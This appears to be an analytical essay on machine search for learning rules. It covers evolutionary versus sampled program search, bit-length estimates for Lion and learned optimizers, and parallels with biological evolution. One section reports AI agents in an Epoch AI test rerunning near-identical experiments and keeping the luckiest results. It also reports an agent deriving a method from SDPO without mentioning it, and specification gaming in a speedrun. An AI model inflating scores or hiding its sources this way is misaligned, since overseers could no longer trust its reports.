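The October paper compared the same three systems with independent sampling. An independent sample uses about a sixth as many tokens as an evolved program, because the prompt contains only the task. An evolutionary prompt also includes the current program and some earlier ones, and it grows during the run. Comparisons that give both methods the same number of programs therefore give evolution about six times as many tokens.

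Plain repeated sampling was nearly as good as evolution on four of the five tasks when both used the same number of tokens. Across the 12 combinations of system and task that involved these four, evolution's best score was at most 5% higher than sampling's, and in one combination sampling was slightly ahead. On the fifth task, the Heilbronn problem, evolution was 23 to 28% better with all three systems. This problem asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

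Counting tokens explains less of this than the paper's title suggests. With equal numbers of programs, evolution's lead on the same 12 combinations was already no more than 6%, and counting tokens lowered its average lead over all 15 from 9% to 7%. Checking the winning programs made a much larger difference in transaction scheduling, where an apparent fivefold lead shrank to 2% after the researchers excluded programs that skipped transactions. The comparison also stopped when sampling had nearly levelled off and evolution was still improving, so evolution's lead could grow in longer searches.

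For learning rules, the number of programs may be the fairer measure. In the optimizer search by Mroueh and colleagues, training took most of the time, so producing candidates more quickly would have saved little. Neither IBM paper includes a task of this kind, so they don't show whether evolution helps to find learning rules. Oved and colleagues attribute evolution's success on Heilbronn to a long series of possible improvements, each building on the last. AutoML-Zero's search had such a series too, but it started from empty programs. A language model can start with most of those improvements already in place, so evolution has fewer left to find.

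### Inventing a method or remembering one

AutoML-Zero's search had to assemble an approximate form of backpropagation from simpler operations. A language model that writes the same code may be repeating code that appeared many times in its training data. It might produce a known rule on the first attempt, and the number of attempts would then not indicate how hard the rule is to find.

One way to separate the two is to ask for a method too recent to be in the model's training data. The research group Epoch AI did this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique from early 2026 in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing training method, but no internet access, and asked them to invent a better one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers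 then compared the gains with SDPO's.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after correcting for the slower training it caused, and 35% without that correction. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's gain seems to have come from older published methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest results, although they had noted that this would inflate their scores. AutoML-Zero removed old programs to guard against the same kind of luck, whereas here people had to find it by going through the records.

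Two newer models came out while Epoch AI was preparing its results, and the SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score, with a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. The model did not mention SDPO in its write-up, but it had searched the provided code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither model matched the original result, and neither did Fable 5 when it received the full paper. The models therefore had trouble making SDPO work even when they had access to the idea.

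Such a test soon becomes unreliable, since a method that is new to one model may be in the training data of the next. Within a few months, a newer model could get the same score by recalling the method rather than inventing it. The other safeguards also have gaps. Sygkounas and colleagues banned some known techniques, but the model could still combine others. Mroueh and colleagues had a language model judge each candidate's originality, but its judgment depends on the same literature. A model without internet access can still recall papers from its training data.

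The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as little time or as few steps as possible. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, uses it to measure agents' contributions against a record of human progress. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran agents without internet access on a version that started at 3,290 training steps and had a human record of 2,600. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and all the successful ingredients resembled published ones. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest on CIFAR-10. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved mostly by shortening training from 10.5 passes over the data to between 9 and 9.75, whereas Fable added new ideas to the starting solution.

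Such agents can help laboratories by automating much of the work around a learning algorithm, even without inventing a new one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments. Given a fairly vague request, the model also carried out the later stages of training for the smaller Luna model.

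## How short are the discovered rules, and how much did people supply?

Searches that don't use a language model also start with human knowledge, because people supply the operations, inputs, tasks and starting programs. To judge what a search added, it helps to count the bits in the finished rule and how many of them were in place before the search began.

### Counting the bits in Lion

In the search language of Chen and colleagues, Lion takes six statements, where lr is the learning rate:

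```
c = interp(g, m, 0.9)
c = sign(c)
m = interp(g, m, 0.99)
d = w * λ
c = c + d
c = c * lr
```

Writing a statement means choosing a function, its inputs and the variable that stores the result. Choosing one of the 45 functions takes log₂ 45 = 5.5 bits. Choosing each input from six variables (w, g, m, lr, c and d) or a new constant takes log₂ 7 = 2.8 bits. Choosing one of the six variables to store the result takes log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits.

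| Statement | Function | Inputs | Result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = interp(g, m, 0.9) | 5.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 16.5 |
| c = sign(c) | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 10.9 |
| m = interp(g, m, 0.99) | 5.5 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 16.5 |
| d = w * λ | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 13.7 |
| c = c + d | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 13.7 |
| c = c * lr | 5.5 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 13.7 |

The statements take 85 bits, and marking the end of the program adds about 6. The three constants take about 7 bits each at two digits of precision. The total is roughly 110 bits, less than the 128 a computer normally uses to store the words "gradient descent". Another reasonable way of counting could change this estimate by 10 or 20 bits. The paper's appendix lists 43 functions instead of 45, but that changes the total by less than half a bit.

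The search itself did not produce a program this short. The same count, without constants, gives these lengths for the earlier stages:

| Program | Statements | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW, the starting point | 9 | 138 |
| Raw evolved program | 21 | 306 |
| After automatic removal of statements with no effect | 12 | 180 |
| Lion | 6 | 85 |

Evolution more than doubled the length of the program. An automatic analysis then removed about 126 bits, and the final simplification, done partly by hand, removed another 95. Chen and colleagues note that evolution shortens programs when it can no longer insert statements, so part of that last step could also be automated.

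### Rules stored as weights

A learned optimizer is much longer than Lion. The network in Celo2 has between 230 and 310 weights, depending on how one counts its inputs. At the usual precision of 32 bits per weight, they take up 7,400 to 9,900 bits, which is 70 to 90 times as many as Lion.

Most of VeLO's weights are in its LSTM. With 512 inputs and 512 units, an LSTM has about 4 × 512 × (512 + 512) = 2.1 million weights. VeLO also has layers that prepare the LSTM's inputs and outputs, and Moudgil and colleagues mention a bank of 256 small networks that VeLO mixes to make an update rule for each tensor. In total, VeLO has about 2.6 million weights.

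Oh and colleagues released Disco103 as a set of weights too. If its two recurrent parts, with 256 and 128 units, are both LSTMs, their recurrent connections alone account for 4 × (256² + 128²) ≈ 330,000 weights. Goldie and colleagues give approximate sizes for LPG and OPEN, a learned optimizer for reinforcement learning.

| Rule | Weights | Bits at 32 per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Celo2 | 230 to 310 | 7,400 to 9,900 |
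| OPEN | about 1,000 | 32,000 |
| LPG | about 200,000 | 6.4 million |
| Disco103 | more than 330,000 | more than 10 million |
| VeLO | about 2.6 million | 83 million |

These figures are upper limits on the information in the rules, because most weights would work just as well with less precision and many different sets of weights give nearly the same rule. For Disco103, the figure is an upper limit on only part of the network. On the task in the earlier comparison with Muon, Celo2's network, with its thousands of bits of weights, did about as well as a running average of the gradient, which is a single statement in Lion's language and takes 16.5 bits plus a constant.

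### The length depends on the language

Lion is short partly because Chen and colleagues had already put useful functions into the language. They included interp, which mixes two values, to make programs more compact. Without it, the first statement would become three:

```
a = g * 0.1
b = m * 0.9
c = a + b
```

Replacing one use of interp takes 41 bits instead of 16.5, so replacing both would add 49 bits. If the language also lacked sign and absolute value, Lion would need the square, square root and division from the evolved program, which would add another 27 bits. The rule would take about 160 bits in this smaller language, but only a single statement in a language with Lion as a built-in function.

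Lion saves the most lines by receiving the gradient as an input. The program for AutoML-Zero's two-layer network has to compute the gradient itself, which takes six of the eight lines in Learn, and the last two change the weights.

A result from the 1960s, the invariance theorem, limits how much the choice of language can matter. For any two languages A and B that can express every computation, there is a constant C such that

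|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ C for every x

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. The proof is simple. Any program in B also runs in A if a translator, written in A, comes first. The translator has the same length for every program, so C does not depend on x.

C hardly matters for long programs. A 1,000-bit translator adds only 0.1% to a million-bit program, but is nine times as long as Lion. Under the theorem, Lion could therefore be anywhere from a few bits to over a thousand, depending on the language.

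The theorem doesn't apply to Lion's search language, which has no loops and can't express every computation. The language also lacks matrix multiplication, so it can't express Muon at any length. The search that found RS-MR used a language in which Muon's main operation is a single building block. Whether Lion or Muon is the simpler rule therefore depends on the language chosen.

### What people fixed beforehand

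The language is only one of the things people supplied. The table lists the main choices for six of the finds.

| Find | Starting point | Supplied by people | Left to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero's best program | Empty program | Three functions, one example at a time, 65 operations, tasks | Model, starting values and training procedure |
| Lion | AdamW | Gradient, 45 functions, two stored variables, final selection and clean-up | Formula for the update and for the stored variables |
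| DQNReg | DQN's loss | Networks, operations, training games | One added term |
| VeLO | Random weights | Gradient, running averages, signals about training progress, task generator | How to turn these inputs into an update |
| Celo2 | Random weights | Running averages, Muon's operation, scale of the update, learning-rate schedule | Direction of the update |
| Disco103 | Random weights | Value function, form of the predictions, training games | Targets for the policy and the predictions |

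Random starting weights can make a learned optimizer look more independent of human designs than it is. VeLO's inputs include averages of the gradient over three timescales and averages of its square, as in Adam. Metz and colleagues also gave it nine inputs that indicate how much of the training run is over. These inputs made a step-size schedule easy to learn, although nobody programmed one. The researchers also multiplied every update by the overall magnitude of the tensor's weights, so the network did not have to discover that large weights need large steps.

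People can also tune a rule's design outside the automated search. Moudgil and colleagues tried four network sizes for Celo2 and four decay rates for its average of squared gradients, and kept the values that gave the lowest loss on a language model with 30 million parameters. Celo2's weights were learned only on tiny image tasks, but its design was chosen partly by testing on language, so its success on larger language models is less surprising than it seems. These choices contain only a few bits of information, but the network size alone made a large difference to the loss.

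The choice of proxy tasks affects which rule the search finds. When Chen and colleagues used less data in the proxy tasks, they were more likely to find rules with better regularization. One such rule multiplies the weight decay by the dot product of the weights and the gradient. Shorter searches tended to give simple variants of AdamW.

Even a finished rule needs human input. Chen and colleagues used learning rates for Lion from 0.00003 to 0.003 and values of λ from 0.005 to 10. In steps of about a factor of three, those ranges give a user five learning rates and about eight values of λ to choose from. Specifying the right pair adds about 5 bits, and the user may have to find it again for every new task.

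### Had people nearly finished the work?

A sceptic could say that the search for Lion only completed something people had almost finished. The distance from AdamW to Lion is indeed short. Starting from the AdamW program in the paper, three mutations of the kind the search used are enough:

```
g2 = square(g)
m = interp(g, v, 0.9)       # was interp(g, m, 0.9)
v = interp(g, v, 0.999)     # was interp(g2, v, 0.999)
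sqrt_v = sqrt(v)
update = m / sqrt_v
update = sign(m)            # new statement
wd = w * 0.01
update = update + wd
lr = lr * 0.001
update = update * lr
```

This is Lion with a decay rate of 0.999 instead of 0.99 for the stored average, which is now v. The division and the statements for g2 and sqrt_v no longer have any effect. The order of the mutations matters. If the new statement comes first, the program takes the sign of a single average, which did slightly worse than AdamW in the later image tests. Changing v then has no effect, because nothing uses it. The last mutation makes m depend on v and produces Lion.

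The starting program has 18 inputs, each with about ten possible replacements, so specifying one change takes log₂ 180 = 7.5 bits. Specifying the new statement and its position takes about 15 bits. With the choice of mutation type included each time, the total is about 35 bits, compared with 85 for specifying Lion from scratch. By this estimate, the starting program supplied more than half of the rule.

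One of Lion's constants also seems to come straight from AdamW, which had 0.9 in the same place. The paper's simplified program gives the constant as 0.899, but the raw program has 0.8999999761581421, which is 0.9 stored as a 32-bit number. People arrived at the other decay rate, 0.99, partly by rounding. The raw constants give 0.9 × 1.1091 = 0.998, while the shortened ones give 0.997.

Taking the sign also predates Lion. Chen and colleagues name signSGD, a human-designed optimizer from 2018, as the method most similar to Lion, and cite a related method from 1993. Lion differs from signSGD in how it updates and uses the momentum.

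The search still contributed to the discovery of Lion. The project generated a few million candidates, enough for blind sampling to be expected to hit a target of about 22 bits, but not one of 35 bits. Either selection made up the difference, or many other routes led to rules as good as Lion. People had also used AdamW and sign-based methods for years without combining their parts in this way.

AutoML-Zero is the best evidence against the sceptic's view, because its main experiment began with empty programs and had no operation for derivatives. The best program still computes a correct gradient. But it has no hidden layer, so its gradient is just the error times products of the inputs and requires no backpropagation through another layer.

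The search that rediscovered backpropagation had more help, because it started from random code of the right length and allowed only the operations a two-layer network needs. Limiting the operations reduced the information needed to choose the three in Predict alone from 17.6 bits to 4.8. So the evidence that search can find gradient descent from nearly nothing is good for models without hidden layers but much weaker for backpropagation.

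Real and colleagues acknowledge that implicit bias remains in their search space despite their efforts to reduce it. According to *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a search that starts from scratch is generally less biased, but building in human knowledge can make it faster.

### Turning a network into short code

If a network's weights contain much less information than their number suggests, a short formula may be able to replace the network. Lu and colleagues made this kind of replacement by hand. Their learned penalty for PPO depends on only two quantities, so they could see its shape in a plot and write down a formula, DPO.

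Symbolic distillation automates this step. It computes the network's outputs for many inputs, then evolves a formula that gives nearly the same outputs. This takes much less computation than evolving a learning rule directly, because testing a formula doesn't require training a model.

Goldie and colleagues compared symbolic distillation with two other ways of obtaining a rule for reinforcement learning. One trains a network and uses it directly as the rule. The other has a language model, o3-mini, improve a known algorithm over several rounds. They tested the rules on the tasks used in the search and on new ones. In the table, LPO is the learned penalty from which Lu and colleagues derived DPO.

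| Rule to be found | Inputs | Trained network | Formula fitted to the network | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | 7 | Good on search tasks | About as good as the network | Worse on search tasks, best on new ones |
| Simple optimizer | 8 | Failed to learn in one of two searches | Poor | Best on both |
| OPEN without memory | about 20 | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| OPEN with memory | 20 | Good on search tasks | Not tried | Better on new tasks |
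| LPG | 19 | Worked | Not tried | Not tried |

No method was best everywhere. Only the trained network could use many inputs, and Goldie and colleagues consider it the most scalable method but the hardest to interpret. The language model's rules were the easiest to read and often worked well on new tasks, partly because they stayed close to the known algorithms they started from. The best one for OPEN with memory was very similar to Adam. The language model's rules also used learning rates that the researchers had tuned for each task, an advantage the networks did not have. For LPG, the language model had no suitable known algorithm to start from.

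Symbolic distillation worked with seven inputs, struggled with eight and failed with about 20, where the formulas it found were almost constant. A rule with memory is harder still to distill, because its output also depends on earlier inputs. Researchers cited by Goldie and colleagues distilled a single-input optimizer by giving the formula the input's last 20 values. For LPG, this would mean 19 × 20 = 380 inputs. Naming an input in the formula would then take 8.6 bits, compared with 2.8 for seven inputs, and a formula that used every input once would need over 3,200 bits just to name them.

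Chen and colleagues expected programs to transfer to new tasks better than networks do, but Goldie and colleagues found no sign that converting a network into a formula improves transfer. Training a second network of the same size to imitate the first often helped a little, although it doesn't make the rule easier to read. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once because of the cost, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

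Symbolic distillation can fail even when a short rule exists, because the evolved formula has to match the network's outputs, including quirks that don't improve training. Lu and colleagues left spikes of this kind out of DPO, but an automatic method that scores formulas only by how closely they match the network would penalize that omission.

### What an update rule leaves out

Lion's 110 bits cannot train a model by themselves. In the training loop that Chen and colleagues show, other code sets the initial weights, picks a batch of data, computes the gradient and chooses the learning rate for each step. The gradient computation includes the model's architecture and loss function. AutoML-Zero's programs include the model and its initial values, but the data and the order of the steps still come from outside the program.

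These other parts can matter more than the rule. Replacing AdamW with Lion raised ViT-B/16's ImageNet accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while keeping AdamW and adding strong data augmentation raised it by more than 4. After pretraining on 300 million images and fine-tuning at a higher resolution, the same model reached 84.2% with AdamW and 84.7% with Lion.

Disco103 also depends on code outside its weights. The page for *disco-103*, a PyTorch version of the rule, describes a training class with a store of past experience, 32 gradient steps in its inner loop, limits on the size of each gradient, and a second copy of the agent's network that slowly follows the first. People designed all of these, and a user who downloads only the weights has to supply them.

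## How far does the comparison with biological evolution hold?

Biological evolution is the obvious precedent for a machine search for learning algorithms, because it produced animals that learn, although nobody supplied an optimizer, a loss function or a training loop. The genome corresponds to the program, because it passes from parent to offspring with random changes. An animal's lifetime corresponds to the inner loop, in which experience changes the brain, and its number of offspring corresponds to the score. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) also describes animals as the product of an outer loop of evolution around an inner loop of learning.

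An animal passes on its genes but not what it has learned. AutoML-Zero likewise kept each program's code and discarded its trained weights. But genes also direct the growth of a body and brain before much learning can start, and Lion's program does nothing comparable.

### Chalmers's 35-bit genomes

Chalmers (1990), in *The Evolution of Learning*, turned the comparison into an experiment. Each genome was a string of 35 bits that encoded a rule for changing the connections of a single-layer network. The rule could use only four quantities available at the connection: its weight w, the input a, the output o and the correct output t. It had the form

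Δw = k₀(k₁w + k₂a + k₃o + k₄t + k₅wa + k₆wo + k₇wt + k₈ao + k₉at + k₁₀ot)

Five bits set k₀, which could be zero or a power of two between 1/256 and 64, with either sign. Each of the other ten coefficients took three bits and could be 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. With k₀ = 4, k₈ = −2, k₉ = 2 and the rest zero, the formula becomes

Δw = 4(−2ao + 2at) = 8a(t − o)

which is the delta rule with a learning rate of 8.

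Chalmers prepared 30 simple tasks, such as detecting whether the fifth of five inputs was on, and picked 20 at random for each run. To score a genome, the system gave a network random weights, trained it with the genome's learning rule for ten passes over a task's examples, and measured its accuracy. The score was the average accuracy over the 20 tasks, and 50% meant the network had learned nothing.

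The population had 40 genomes and evolved for 1,000 generations. Genomes with higher scores left more copies. Most copies swapped a stretch of bits with another copy, and each bit had a 1% chance of flipping.

The initial random genomes all scored between 40% and 60%. After 1,000 generations, the best rule from each of ten runs scored 92.3% on average. Two of the ten were the delta rule, and Chalmers estimates that about 20% of all runs produced it. Two others were close variants, and one, 8(a − 0.5)(t − o), scored 98.3%, slightly more than the better of the two delta rules.

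Each run tried 40,000 genomes, including repeats, out of 2³⁵, or 34 billion. That is only one in 860,000, but many genomes encode the delta rule. Eight coefficients have to be zero, and each zero has two codes because its sign doesn't matter. The other two must have the same size, with three choices, and opposite signs, with two choices. Finally, k₀ can have any of 15 sizes. This gives

2⁸ × 3 × 2 × 15 = 23,040

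genomes, or one in 1.5 million, which is about 20.5 bits. A blind search with 40,000 attempts would find one of them in just under 3% of runs, so evolution succeeded about seven times as often. The real advantage was probably larger, because many of the 23,040 have learning rates that are far too small or too large to be useful. Still, the figure is close to the factor of 5 that Real and colleagues measured for linear regression.

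The target was only 20.5 bits away because of how Chalmers set up the formula. He admits that it was "not entirely coincidental" that the formula could express the delta rule, and adds that evolving backpropagation this way would take a code that was either very complex or rigged to allow it.

Chalmers also varied the number of tasks. Rules that evolved on a single task scored 89.7% on it but only 53% on new ones. With about ten tasks the gap nearly disappeared, and with 20 the scores were 92.3% and 91.9%. Chalmers compares the rules from single-task runs to innate abilities, since they develop one particular skill and can't learn others.

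### Searching for rules like the brain's

Chalmers's networks received the correct answer for every example, which Chalmers concedes is not very plausible for a living brain. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, evolved rules that received neither correct answers nor rewards. Their rules are Hebbian, which means that a connection changes according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. If x is the activity of the sending neuron and y that of the receiving one, the change is

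Δw = η(Axy + Bx + Cy + D)

Every connection has its own values of η, A, B, C and D. The weights start at random values in each trial, and the rules then change them at every step as the agent moves. Only the outer loop, which runs evolution strategies, uses the reward.

In a car-racing game, the best evolved rules scored 872 on average, compared with 711 for a network whose fixed weights came from the same kind of search. In a second experiment, the search used an intact four-legged robot and one with a damaged right front leg. The evolved rules could also control a robot with a damaged left front leg, but the fixed weights could not.

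These rules are not compact. The robot's network has 12,288 connections with five coefficients each, so its "genome" of 61,440 numbers is five times as large as the network. With so many coefficients and no reward for the network to learn from, the rules themselves probably encode much of the skill of walking, just as Chalmers's single-task rules encoded much of their task.

Other researchers have searched for much shorter rules in networks of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses as real neurons do. Jordan, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving interpretable plasticity for spiking networks*, evolved compact formulas so that people could understand the results. Confavreux, Agnes and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing complexity, performance and plausibility to meta learn plasticity rules*, used a formula with six adjustable numbers for each type of connection. In one task,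 the network had to respond more strongly to a familiar stimulus than to a new one. Two searches from the same starting point solved this task with clearly different rules.

When Confavreux and colleagues used a larger formula with 21 numbers, the resulting rules were less reliable in simulations that ran longer than those in the search. Some also made neurons fire in ways that neurons in a real brain would not. To prevent this, the researchers had to adjust the scoring function by hand many times and restart the search each time.

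In a larger project, Confavreux, Harrington and colleagues (2025) found thousands of sets of four rules, one for each combination of excitatory and inhibitory neurons. They selected the sets only for keeping the network's activity stable. According to *Memory by a thousand rules*, simple forms of memory, such as detecting that a stimulus is new, appeared almost unavoidably as a by-product.

In *Discovering Heterogeneous Synaptic Plasticity Rules via Large-Scale Neural Evolution*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) evolved 4,000 rules over 150 generations in a model of a mouse's visual cortex. The model had to detect whether an image differed from the one before, a task on which guessing is right 50% of the time. The researchers kept 70 of the final rules, and nearly half had the simplest possible form, in which a connection changes whenever the sending neuron fires. The best of these simple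 rules was right 70.3% of the time, compared with 71.9% for the best rule overall, which has five terms.

The simplest form was common partly because the search also rewarded simplicity. The formulas are also longer than they look, because each term has separate coefficients for different types of connection. The 25 possible terms have more than 2,600 coefficients in total, so even a one-term rule has about 100.

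The evolved rules learned the task within 100 trials, whereas Adam needed nearly 5,000 times as many. But the search had already scored up to 600,000 rules on the same two tasks, with 100 training trials per task, or about 120 million trials in total. Ye and colleagues therefore don't claim that their rules are better than Adam. They suggest that evolution can build knowledge of a task into a learning rule, which would explain how some animals learn certain things so quickly.

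Because such different rules work about equally well, a search has many possible targets, which makes it easier. For the same reason, finding a rule that works doesn't show that brains use it. However, the tasks were simple, and far fewer rules may be able to learn many difficult things.

### A genome too small to list the brain's connections

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte. Zador compares this with the brain, which has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a full list would need

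10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 600,000 times as many as the genome holds. A tiny worm, *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome could list them all. A large brain's genome has to contain rules for wiring instead. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, which suggests that the genome contains more than a short, general learning rule. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt as soon as they hatch. Closely related species of deer mice dig different kinds of burrows, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

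Selection favours innate ability, because a species that performs at 98% of its adult level at birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to learn, provided that both reach the same adult level. Learning is useful when an animal needs to know things that can't be encoded in its genome in advance, such as where the fruit trees are. The genome's wiring rules therefore specify a great deal of useful structure, and learning adds to it. In Zador's view, training an artificial network from random weights corresponds to evolution and learning combined.

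The bottleneck therefore only loosely limits the length of the learning rule. Six billion bits is about 70 times the size of VeLO's weights and more than 50 million times the length of Lion, so the brain's learning rule would fit whether it were as short as Lion or thousands of times longer.

### Compressing a network into a genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested how far a network's wiring can be compressed without losing its abilities. Zador was one of the researchers. They gave every neuron a binary label and trained a small "genomic" network that takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the weight between them. The procedure repeats three steps:

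1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the genomic network to reproduce the large network's weights.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those the genomic network generates, and start again.

The table shows how well the large network performed with the generated weights, before any further training.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Accuracy at "birth" | Accuracy with normal training |
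|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

A network that plays the video game BeamRider started out playing at close to its trained level after being compressed by a factor of about 3,500. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the reported compression factor was only 4.9.

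The researchers expected the compressed wiring to help with related tasks, and in some cases it did. Wiring compressed from handwritten digits slightly slowed a network learning to classify clothing. Wiring compressed from CIFAR-10 cut training on house numbers from about 20 passes over the data to one, as much as copying all the original weights did. When only the first layer came from CIFAR-10, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes and the uncompressed one after 4.8. But transferring only the last two layers was worse than starting from random weights, because those layers were too specific to the original images.

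Compression gave the networks higher initial accuracy but did not make them learn faster. On CIFAR-10, their accuracy rose along the same curve as a random network's, starting from a later point. The learning rule stayed the same throughout, so the experiment is evidence for compact innate wiring but not for a better learning rule. Even the smallest genomic network for digits has 613 numbers, which take about 20,000 bits at 32 bits each, roughly 180 times the length of Lion.

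Both loops also used gradients, and the trained weights fed back into the "genome", as if animals could inherit what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Their results show that compact genomes of this kind exist, but not how long natural selection would take to find one.

Barabási, Beynon and colleagues (2023), in *Complex computation from developmental priors*, went further with wiring rules modelled on how genes guide the growth of connections. Their network, specified by about 160 numbers (a 4,000-fold compression), recognized over 80% of handwritten digits. But random patterns with a similar number of adjustable values did about as well, so the accuracy probably comes more from how easy the digits are to recognize than from the gene-like rules.

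### What each difference does to an estimate

Evolution and machine search differ in several ways, so how much search one needed doesn't reliably indicate how much the other would need. Each difference makes a good learning rule look either easier or harder to find than it is.

| Difference | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|
| Natural selection rewarded reproduction, not learning as such | Evolution makes the search look harder |
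| Evolution also had to produce cells, bodies and immune systems | Evolution makes the search look harder |
| Evolution had no gradients to follow | Evolution makes the search look harder |
| Evolution tested whole lives in a rich world | Evolution makes the search look easier |
| Machine searches use small proxy tasks that people chose | Machine searches make it look easier |
| People supply gradients, operations and starting programs | Machine searches make it look easier |

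Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that much of evolution had nothing to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, constantly evolve against each other. A larger brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection can work against it even where it would be useful. The same lethal mutations occur again and again, whereas a programmer can filter out their equivalents, as Chen and colleagues did with invalid programs.

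Evolution's rich environment, however, gave it an advantage over machine search. Nature provided realistic physics, other animals and entire lifetimes of experience without using any computing power. A machine search has to simulate these or make do with less. DiscoRL's rules, for instance, improved as their training environments became more varied. A search that uses less computation on its tests may finish quickly because it accepts a worse rule. Shulman and Bostrom doubt, though, that the best training world would closely resemble nature, since people could design one that rewards the right abilities more directly.

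They also estimate the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, that makes 10²⁴ neurons in total, and other animals might raise this to 10²⁵. Simulating a neuron takes between about 1 and 10¹⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also have to run the simulation a billion times faster than real time.

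Shulman and Bostrom estimate that reproducing the evolution of human-level intelligence would require 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, although multiplying their own figures gives at least 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 reached 10¹⁶. Avoiding evolution's inefficiencies could lower the requirement by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and they see no good way to tell which. The estimate covers human-level intelligence as a whole, and a search for a learning rule alone might need much less computation.

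Random draws alone would have found only short targets, which is why selection mattered so much. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Baum that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have ever lived. If each had been an independent random draw, together they could be expected to hit a target of only 100 to 133 bits, about the length of Lion. Baum concluded that evolution can't have worked by brute force.

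### Observers only see evolution's successes

David Chalmers, who ran the 1990 experiment, and the roboticist Hans Moravec have both argued that human intelligence is evidence that artificial intelligence is feasible, because if a blind process could produce intelligence, engineers should be able to as well. Shulman and Bostrom point out that any intelligent species would find that evolution had succeeded on its own planet, whether intelligence evolves on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Our own existence therefore may not show which of these is the case.

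What our existence tells us about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve depends on an unsettled question in probability theory. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings. All of them come from planets where intelligence evolved, however rare such planets are, so our existence is no evidence of how hard it was. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour theories on which more observers exist. If intelligence evolved easily, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers, and this outweighs almost any evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom note that many will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no data. The same reasoning also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance of infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they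 exist.

Even under self-sampling, the history of life provides some evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, as long as that evidence comes from developments that observers did not need in order to exist. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless have good memories and use tools. Crows and elephants also became intelligent on separate branches. Human observers could have existed without any of these animals, so their intelligence suggests that evolving this level of intelligence from a simple nervous system is not extremely hard.

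In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations for this. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from such a beginning. The step from a crow or an octopus to a human may be the hard one. Or the common ancestor may by luck have had a type of brain that was unusually easy to extend.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is probably rare because its evolution on Earth took most of the period in which the planet can support life. There is no obvious reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is more likely to be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, intelligence should have appeared much earlier on Earth, so a far longer time is likelier.

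But the same reasoning limits the number of very unlikely steps. If n such steps must happen in sequence, the chance of completing them all by time t is proportional to tⁿ. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so humans appeared about 80% of the way through. With seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that produce intelligence would do so this early. With 100 steps, about one in 5 billion would. Hundreds of such steps are therefore very unlikely, but a single step could still have been almost impossibly hard, because when we see only successes, a step that normally takes ten times the available period looks the same as one that takes a million times that period.

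The evidence from evolution has a serious gap when it comes to learning rules. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, before the lines leading to octopuses, crows and humans separated. If the basic mechanism for changing connections between neurons dates from the same period, all these animals inherited it. Their intelligence then shows that evolution could build on a working learning rule several times, but not how hard the rule was to find.

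Researchers can avoid this problem in machine searches because they can count the failures. Chalmers published the results of all ten runs, including the eight that did not find the delta rule.
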